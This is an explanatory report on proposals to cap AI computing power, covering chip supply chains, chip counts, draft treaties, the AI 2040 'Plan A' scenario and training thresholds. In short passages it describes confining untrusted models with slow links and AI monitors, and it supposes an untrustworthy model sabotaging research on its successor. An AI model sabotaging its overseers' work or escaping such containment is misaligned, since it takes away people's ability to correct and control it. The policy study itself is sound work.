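# Worlds in which policy caps AI computing power: design, enforcement and economic effects

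## Why limits on chips can limit AI

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computing power, or "compute", a company or government may use for artificial intelligence. Proposals for such caps are based on the fact that the most capable AI systems need at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few firms can make. Whoever controls the supply and use of these chips therefore has some control over how far the systems advance.

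No cap on AI training is in force anywhere as of December 2026. Several governments attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Developers may still build those models. The United States also restricts which chips China may buy, which limits China's supply but does not cap the size of any training run.

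### Training, inference and the units

An AI model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or other work. The same chips can do both training and inference.

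A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. For the language models behind chatbots, a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would then take 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run publicly known by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

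Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. At its rated speed, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to do the computation that went into Grok 4, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. Real runs take longer because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

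The unit compares only arithmetic. Li reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in one year, while raw arithmetic had grown only 2.6× (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Li's index also counts memory and communication between chips, so a cap written purely in FLOP/s would miss part of what newer hardware adds.

More training computation has tended to produce more capable models because it allows a larger model, more data or both. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting gain in general performance as predictable. Developers have acted on this, and Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. However, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) noted that extrapolating from the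 size of a training run could not yet reliably predict which particular abilities the model would have. A limit on training computation is therefore only a proxy for a limit on the abilities that worry governments, and it becomes a less accurate one as better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation.

Inference further complicates limits on chips. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular product runs many copies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which it used for research, training and serving around a billion users. With one million, a laboratory could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A fleet that a company builds for its customers is thus big enough for very large training runs,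 so a regime that forbids such runs but permits inference has to track both the number of chips and what they are used for.

### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

An AI model has three technical ingredients, compute, data and algorithms, and skilled people supply all three. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, used their own judgement to rate the ingredients and the trained model on four properties: detectability (how easily an outsider can find the thing), excludability (how easily its holder can keep others from using it), quantifiability (how easily anyone can measure it) and how concentrated its supply is.

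| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute rates highly as a target for regulation mostly because it is physical. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Large data centres need permits and a grid connection, and one of the biggest, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has capital costs of about $35 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. A chip's owner can shut others out, most crudely by unplugging it, and while the chip is running one user's computation, nobody else can use it. An algorithm has neither property, because once it is published, anyone can copy it for free and the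 original holder still has it. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Detection still has limits. An operator could put a cluster underground or inside another industrial building, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. A satellite picture of a data centre also reveals nothing about the model inside it.

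Most proposals target training because the trained model scores poorly. Its weights are a file that a thief, or anyone who downloads a released model, can copy without trace and run on modest hardware. Shavit considered enforcing rules after training but rejected the idea because it would mean policing people's use of their own computers. A large training run is the last stage at which AI development is still rare, expensive and conspicuous.

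### The supply chain, and what each step lets a government do

The chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars. A government with authority over ASML can decide where new factories for advanced chips may open. This control works slowly because factories that already have the machines can keep running. It is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain in China, made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Some analysts also think that manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV, though considerably less efficiently.

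Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses ASML's machines to make about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send it their designs, and most of its plants are in Taiwan. Because production is so concentrated, inspectors at a few sites could record nearly every AI chip as it is made. In the extreme case, authorities could halt production altogether, which Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers feasible because there are so few plants.

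TSMC also carries out the packaging step known as CoWoS, which joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. The other dies go into products such as phones and computers. A limit on all advanced fabrication would therefore affect those products too, while a limit on CoWoS packaging would affect almost only AI.

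High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and it is the most expensive part of an AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. Epoch AI judged it perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip output in late 2025. The South Korean and US governments could ration it. Inspectors could also use the manufacturers' records to check TSMC's figures. Each type of chip needs a known amount of memory, so deliveries beyond what the declared chips require would point to undeclared production.

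A few companies design most AI chips. Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips shipped by late 2025 and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use; most of the rest came from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. All but Huawei are American, so the US Congress alone could require most new AI chips to have particular features, such as firmware that logs activity or a limit on the speed of connections between chips. It could also demand the designers' sales records. Chips already sold are harder to regulate, and Shavit warned that it might not be possible to add such features to many of them.

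Ownership of the finished chips in data centres is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the computing power they use. A government can therefore limit AI developers by requiring the owners to identify large customers, refuse big jobs that lack approval, or cut the power. The big sites can be found without an intelligence agency. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records that by September 2026 its data centre explorer, which relies on satellite images and permits, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

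Koopmanschap and Barten expect this concentration to last for the coming years, and they think a covert factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility. Different governments control several of the levers, and most of the levers do not reach Huawei's manufacturing chain.

### How many chips exist, and who owns them

The most recent world total, which Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI's data, is 20.2 million AI chips through the end of 2025. Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million of them, a little over three quarters, to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.12 million went to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

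The stock is certainly larger by now. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running page of its findings, puts shipments of Google's TPU chips at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the computing power that the industry adds each quarter has been doubling every nine months. Measured by computing power, sales up to the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents, a figure that is easy to confuse with the chip count because the two happen to be nearly the same. Epoch AI estimates that some 16 million of those H100-equivalents were in operation.

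The chips counted here as "traced" are tracked less closely than they would be under a treaty. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* come from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, not from a register of serial numbers. They show who owns the chips but not which buildings house them, and they leave out chips smuggled into China. The total is also uncertain. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the count covers only the five largest designers. An error of 10% in the total would be two million chips, twice the remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unexplained. The missing million is the difference between estimates, so it could be a good deal smaller or larger, and it is weak evidence of how many chips anyone has deliberately hidden.

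If additions kept doubling every nine months, a register that recorded only new chips would soon cover most of the world's AI computing power. The installed total would grow at about the same rate as additions, and the chips that exist today would supply only around a sixth of it two years from now. However, a cap that cut production would slow the shift to new chips, so the older, poorly recorded ones would matter for longer.

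### Where the idea came from

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to draw attention to computing power as a means of controlling AI. In March 2023 Shavit, then at Harvard, published a design for verifying how chips are used, modelled on nuclear arms control. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check which. Under Shavit's design, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers would keep records of each training run that could account for those snapshots, and governments would track new chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips.

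Shavit acknowledged the design's limits. It depended on the most advanced models continuing to need large training runs, it did not cover small runs on consumer hardware, and it left several technical problems for others to solve. The industry had also already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the design required, and less than three years later that number had reached 20 million.

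In November 2023, a draft treaty went beyond monitoring to prohibition, with a global compute cap as its main provision. It would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation, and an international agency, still to be negotiated, would enforce the ban. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a broader range of things governments might do with compute, including a registry of chips, subsidies for beneficial projects, and caps enforced through physical limits on the connections between chips. They prescribed none of these and said they disagreed among themselves about which were desirable. They also advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone, and warned of risks to privacy and of power becoming too concentrated.

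In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four set a numerical threshold for training, and the strictest threshold is a thousand times lower than the loosest. The eight proposals overlap heavily in their methods and focus more on supervising chips that inspectors already know about than on finding unknown ones.

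## What restricted worlds look like in the published scenarios

Proposals that track the same chips with much the same tools would create very different worlds. In one, nobody trains a more capable general model, possibly for decades. In another, governments agree on how fast models should improve, and AI still transforms the economy within ten years. A third starts in the United States alone, with rules for American developers.

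### The halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. That would require solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals that match what people want. The authors think researchers are far from a solution and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping.

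The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so developers could not train even a replacement for today's leading models with today's methods. It would also forbid research that would make violations harder to detect or bring superintelligence closer, since better algorithms would otherwise weaken the training limit.

Much AI activity stays legal under the treaty. Companies may keep running existing models for customers. Small training runs need no permission, while mid-sized runs need approval and must use methods from an approved list. The treaty makes explicit exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility, but larger collections must move into one.

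Users could keep running all existing models only if the halt begins early enough. Scher and colleagues want it to begin before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or that could automate much of AI research. If such a system already exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more intrusive.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country. The paper estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up after a couple of years. It sets no end date for the limits. Conditions for lifting them might include an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence,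 and strong controls on misuse. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. The paper says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but does not count on it being enough.

They concede that the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, so they propose starting with transparency measures and working up to the full agreement.

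The nearest thing to a story of a halt is "Plan S", a short alternative ending in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which mainly recommends a different course. As Hamamoto (2026) recounts in *What Is AI 2040?*, a new American president calls for a worldwide moratorium and China agrees. Chips that used to train models now serve customers, which roughly doubles the amount of AI available to use. By the end of 2030, the member countries hold 99% of the world's AI computing power and all of its advanced chip factories. Covert projects spring up everywhere, but computer scientists come to see AI research much as biologists see human cloning, talented people leave the field, and progress is at least ten times slower than before. These numbers are AI Futures Project's judgement, and the doubling could happen only once because it comes from reassigning a fixed stock of chips.

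Two other designs aim to prevent superintelligence but permit more than the halt does. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would forbid systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, while encouraging powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. Its ceiling on training is a thousand times the halt's, enough to allow a run the size of Grok 4's. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would ban particular dangerous abilities, such as AI that improves other AI, and license large developers instead of banning all large-scale training. Once an international system was stable, scientists would work towards transformative AI that stays under human control.

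### The slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project is a US nonprofit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. On 9 July 2026 it published a scenario showing the course of action it recommends instead, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, told Semafor, and change in the scenario is still very fast by ordinary standards.

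The story begins in 2027, when AI agents already amount to a second American workforce and Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. In 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. In 2029 the president proposes international cooperation. China accepts, partly because its leaders also fear job losses and uncontrollable AI, and partly because they worry about what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first.

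The first measures are crude. According to Hamamoto, the owners of large data centres and the factories that supply them publicly declare their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of 2029, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Meanwhile, all new training stops. Existing models keep serving customers, and both sides fit the data centres running them with devices to confirm that no training takes place there. Most of the world joins by the end of the year, and the members become known as the Consortium.

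This complete stop lasts less than a year. Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open questions, that training resumes in January 2030 because the members quickly become confident that they can prevent the theft of new models' weights. Without that confidence, they could stay paused. The plan depends less on the date than on the assumption that rival governments would eventually agree on whether their protections work.

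From 2030 the Consortium follows four principles. It slows down whenever it needs more time to be confident of safety. It makes almost all AI research public, while customers' use of AI stays private. It spreads AI capabilities widely. It also prefers progress that it can reverse, so it favours bigger training runs over better algorithms, because a government can shut down a data centre but can't undo the leak of an algorithm.

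Public research also brings dozens of firms to the frontier. Every company can read how the leaders train their models, and a ceiling on capabilities keeps the leaders from pulling away. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, explains that existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models, in monitored data centres, and that the two governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Other countries have little say, but they follow the rules in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

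The economy booms in the early 2030s. Robot production takes off in 2032, and in 2033 Americans begin to receive a dividend funded by permit fees on computing power and robots. By 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, about 3,000 times the roughly 20 million that the industry had sold by the end of 2025. They are held under an arrangement designed to destroy the chips if the deal collapses. The restrictions in this slow-scaling world apply to what the chips may do.

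In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops raising the ceiling. The models may not yet be fully trustworthy, so safety depends mainly on confining them. They run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying their weights out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and alert human monitors. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the Consortium pauses at the human level. Over the next few years huge numbers of these models work on alignment. The 2038 chapter is titled "AI Alignment Is Now a Science", and the 2039 chapter is titled "Beginning to Trust AIs".

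In 2040 regulators loosen the limits, although nothing in the deal expires that year. People hand more and more institutions over to AI systems until humans could no longer shut all the systems down, and a careful move toward superintelligence begins. Astral Codex Ten attributes the quick move to superintelligence after the handover to narrative flow, and supports waiting until 2100 if the trusted systems advise it.

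### A cap in one country

In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. About a week later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested rules that the United States could impose on its own companies first. Several of them had also written Plan A, in which the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation, but they now thought the opposite order might be better in practice.

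Their proposals are four options, without a storyline or dates. They call the options tentative and would introduce them mostly in order of difficulty. The simplest, which they see as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers.

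The second option sets minimum shares. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training better models. Auditors would check that the company publishes the code and results of its safety research. They would not have to judge whether the work counts as safety research, because companies gain less from capability work that competitors can read. The government would measure how fast models were improving and adjust the shares. This would be a big change from current practice. In Senate testimony in September 2026, summarised by Hamamoto, Kokotajlo cited estimates that the leading laboratories use about half their computing power for AI research and development.

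A third option restricts which models companies may use to automate their own research. Companies might be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This weakens the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, and it delays the point at which an untrustworthy model could sabotage research on its successor. Lifland and colleagues would adopt this option instead of the second.

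The last option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work was, and the government might require the chance of an existential catastrophe to stay below 1% a month. The authors think this would be the ideal regime if regulators ran it well, but they warn that its reliance on subjective assessments makes it vulnerable to incompetence or abuse. The 1% limit in their example is also permissive, since a company that stayed just under it for a year would run a cumulative risk of about 11%.

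Ordinary use of AI stays legal under all four options, and the first two would push companies to offer more of it. None has a fixed duration, and all are meant to give way to an international agreement as early as possible. How long an American cap could last on its own depends heavily on China. The six-month estimate in the draft treaty assumes that Chinese companies would keep advancing while American ones stopped. Lifland and colleagues expect China to slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Kokotajlo makes the same argument in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, and would invite China to match the American rules once they took effect.

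### Four people under the halt and the slowdown

The treaty and the Plan A storyline are mostly about governments and companies. Their rules still determine a good deal about ordinary people's lives, though the rest has to be inferred.

Under the halt, someone who uses a chatbot for work can keep using it, because Scher and colleagues say that access to current, safe applications continues. But the user can no longer expect a much better version next year. Presumably the model would also become outdated. The company could connect it to a search engine, but retraining it extensively on recent events might exceed the training limit. In Plan A, the same user notices little in 2029 beyond the lack of new releases. From 2030 the models improve again, dozens of firms offer them, and by 2035 the chatbot is as good as a leading specialist in any field. The user's conversations stay private throughout,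 because the transparency rule covers research and exempts inference.

The halt affects university researchers most if they work on AI itself. A biologist can keep using existing models and train small, specialised ones without asking permission. A computer scientist who studies more efficient ways to train general models would have to stop. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, and governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower programmes. A department with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to put them in a monitored facility. Presumably, some doctoral students would need new topics, and departments would argue about which research was allowed. In Plan A, the computer scientist can read the methods of every leading company, which no outsider can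 do today. However, the Consortium steers the field away from algorithmic breakthroughs, so the researcher might not be able to pursue an especially promising result.

A cloud customer rents chips to run its own AI software. Under the halt, any sizeable cluster it rents is in a monitored facility, where inspectors at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. The customer can legally run existing models, but to train its own it may need approval and must use listed methods. The treaty proposal lists leaks of sensitive information among its risks, and a bank or hospital would presumably ask for guarantees before putting its data on chips that inspectors can reach. In Plan A, the customer's everyday use is private, but training is public, or nearly so. The summaries of the scenario do not specify what happens to a firm that wants to train a model on trade secrets, and such firms would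 probably prefer to rent a finished model.

The two worlds differ most for an engineer at a chipmaker. Under the halt, chip production continues, but inspectors record each new chip, and export controls limit sales of chips and manufacturing equipment to countries outside the agreement. The coalition also wants tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that report what they are doing, and engineers would be needed to design them. Orders would probably still fall, because the largest training runs would be illegal. In Plan A, inspectors also work in the factories and the chips go only to licensed customers, but output grows enormously. Since the Consortium prefers progress through bigger training runs, the chip industry supplies much of the improvement in AI that the Consortium allows.

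### What a written scenario can test

The AI Futures Project states on its front page that "Plan A is primarily a recommendation, not a prediction." Its authors hope governments will adopt the plan. The rest of the story, including China's behaviour and the effect on the economy, is what they expect would follow if governments did. According to Hamamoto, five of them put the chance that anything like Plan A happens at between 3% and 15%, and the chance that the race continues at between 25% and 50%.

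*AI 2040* is written as a story because it argues that most AI policy proposals fall apart when someone tries to describe in detail a plausible world in which they succeed. It calls this test "scenario scrutiny". A storyline in which China and the United States verify each other's restraint has to specify who inspects whose buildings and in which year, details that a short policy paper can leave out. In one of the alternative plans in *AI 2040*, an attempted deal fails over inspections because China insists on checking compliance itself and the United States will not let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

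Plan A's detail also makes it easier to criticize than a one-page call for a "verified slowdown", which wouldn't specify how many chips exist in 2034. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan builds up computing power while restricting its use, so if the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster than the one it had prevented. How bad this is depends on what would have happened without the plan. It adds little risk for someone who thinks the current race will almost certainly end in extinction, but for someone who puts that risk at 10% and expects a chip shortage to prevent any sudden leap in AI abilities, Plan A could create a new danger. Larsen responded by suggesting that someone write a version that limits computing power itself, which would also be easier to enforce.

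A scenario cannot show that its opening event is achievable. Plan A assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries act realistically. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this treats the American government as a single person. In reality, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear constitutional claims and the Senate has to consent to treaties. The objection is strong, and it concerns the part of the story that Plan A recommends rather than predicts. It also applies after 2029, because Congress and the courts would have the same powers for the following ten years.

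A single storyline also cannot show how a policy would perform if the world turned out differently. CFG, a European think tank, has written several futures for advanced AI so that policymakers can test a policy against each. In one, progress stalls and AI settles into useful but narrow applications. AI has not stalled in 2026 as that story imagined, but the method covers what would be lost under a cap if the danger it guards against never came, which Plan A leaves out. Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, similarly complained that the scenario format locks in its assumptions and makes events look more coherent than they are.

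The authors have a record as forecasters. They graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* and found that, on quantitative measures, progress had run at about 65% of the pace they assumed. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew almost exactly as forecast, but the top laboratory's lead over its rivals was closer to zero to two months than the three to nine they had expected. That is respectable for a detailed forecast, and it lends some weight to their short-term expectations about technology. It is little evidence about how governments would behave under an unprecedented treaty, or about the economy of the 2030s. The more exact the figures for later years are, the less literally they deserve to be taken. The projected dividend for each American in 2035, for example, went from $1.6 million at launch to about $1 million by October 2026.

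Comparisons between the three worlds are lopsided because the published scenarios differ in depth. Larsen notes that nobody has yet published a scenario nearly as detailed as Plan A for an indefinite halt, a slowdown that starts with domestic rules, an arms-control treaty for chips or a joint international AI project. More of Plan A's weaknesses are visible partly because it is so detailed.

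## Where the cap is set and what it counts

Published proposals to cap AI computation limit the total FLOP used to train a model, the speed of a cluster of chips in FLOP/s, or the share of a company's chips used to improve its models. Each kind of limit would stop some projects that the others would allow. The proposed ceilings on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Limits on total training computation

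A limit on total FLOP restricts the combination of a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight per token, so 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model with 10 billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens. With 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer could train a model a hundred times larger on ten times as much text.

The law also has to define training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts any process that adjusts a model's weights through learning. This includes pre-training, in which the model first learns from a huge dataset, as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of attempting tasks. Writing better prompts for a finished model doesn't count. Chips run faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer might claim that such operations should count for less.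 To prevent this, the treaty uses either the number of operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Existing models need a separate rule. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Since no treaty could recall copies that people have already downloaded, Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models but would forbid more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any one of them. This limit would allow only modest adjustments.

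A limit on total computation catches a very large training run even if the developer does it slowly. It misses the many small experiments companies use to find better algorithms, because each one stays under the limit. It also misses computation used after training. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that a shift toward inference scaling, or giving a finished model more computation for each answer, may undermine rules that cover only training. Anthony Aguirre's proposal covers part of this gap by limiting all the computation that goes into a model's output.

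### Limits on speed

A limit on computing speed applies to hardware, setting either the largest cluster someone may run or the size above which a cluster needs supervision. Inspectors can check it by counting chips before a forbidden training run begins, without knowing what the chips are doing. However, the limit also affects companies that use their clusters only to answer customers' questions, and a developer could obey it and still complete a large training run by taking longer.

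Aguirre wants a speed limit for another reason. Without one, a company could link huge numbers of copies of a legal model and run them as a single, much more powerful system. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, he proposes capping the rate at which an AI system may operate, counting connected models and other software as one system. He acknowledges that as hardware gets faster, a fixed limit will apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single chips.

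FLOP/s is also an incomplete measure of what a cluster can do. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that slow memory or slow connections between chips can leave much of the rated speed unused. They still prefer FLOP and FLOP/s as triggers because the other measures are complex and vary too much between systems. Scher and colleagues also require monitoring for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its speed is below their limit.

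### The proposed levels

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the numbers from the four proposals that specify them.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training supervised or reported above | Further training of an existing model | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Forbidden above 10²³ FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
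| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence needed if it increases abilities | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, with a licence needed above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, with reporting above 10¹⁸ |

The Al Ramiah figure in the table, 10²⁵ FLOP, is an example of the ceilings that regulatory proposals often cite. The paper does not argue for that number in particular. Under the Scher treaty, a developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would submit its code, data and expected FLOP beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run.

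Many well-known models exceed the lowest ceiling. Scher and colleagues, using Epoch AI's data, put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Training any of the three would be illegal under their proposed treaty but legal under the other proposals. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, is fifty times the Al Ramiah ceiling and half of what Miotti and Aguirre would allow.

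Developers disclose little about their biggest runs, so some may be larger than Grok 4's. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they would pass 10²⁷ FLOP about five months after reaching Grok 4's size. The leading companies may well have done this already. One reason for doubt, given in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is that larger clusters take longer to build and investors prefer to fund them in stages.

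The level of the ceiling would also determine which companies it restricts. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would at first restrict only the richest few companies, while one of 10²⁴ would restrict nearly everyone who trains a competitive general model, including those who give their models away.

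The levels differ so much mainly because the ceiling serves a different purpose in each plan. Scher and colleagues rely on theirs to stop progress. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the ceiling too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. They also note that arms treaties have set limits below what countries already possessed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Aguirre uses his ceiling as a backstop against superintelligence. He concedes that unless a ceiling is quite low, it probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society, and he relies on licensing and strict legal liability for that. Both proposals describe their numbers as starting points, and any of these ceilings would have to come down as algorithms improved.

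### How long a run takes, and the 16-chip rule

A ceiling on total FLOP and a limit on speed are connected by the time a run takes. Multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each gives the cluster's peak speed. Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the peak has to be multiplied by the utilisation, which is the fraction of it that the run achieves. Dividing the run's total FLOP by this actual speed gives its length in seconds:

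**training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)**

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second (FLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit rating. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them deliver 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about five years. At the same utilisation, 100,000 H100s deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days.

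Scher and colleagues chose their 16-chip rule with this kind of calculation in mind. They assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic, and calculate that 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On either set of assumptions, a group that stays below the monitoring threshold would need years for a forbidden run, and by then its chips and methods would be out of date.

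The 16-chip rule protects the lower thresholds much less well. Sixteen chips can pass the 10²² FLOP line within weeks without inspection. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. The gap is more serious for the limit on further training. At 40% utilisation, 16 chips perform 10²³ FLOP in about six months, and on Scher and colleagues' own assumptions they need only ten weeks. Someone could download a strong model and retrain it beyond the limit on hardware that nobody monitors, even though doing so would break the treaty.

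Small groups could also pool their chips. Ten groups with 16 chips each would cut the five-year run to six months if pooling caused no loss of efficiency. The treaty therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on one job. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are allowed in a building, but adding a third brings all three under monitoring. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to be lowered to eight chips.

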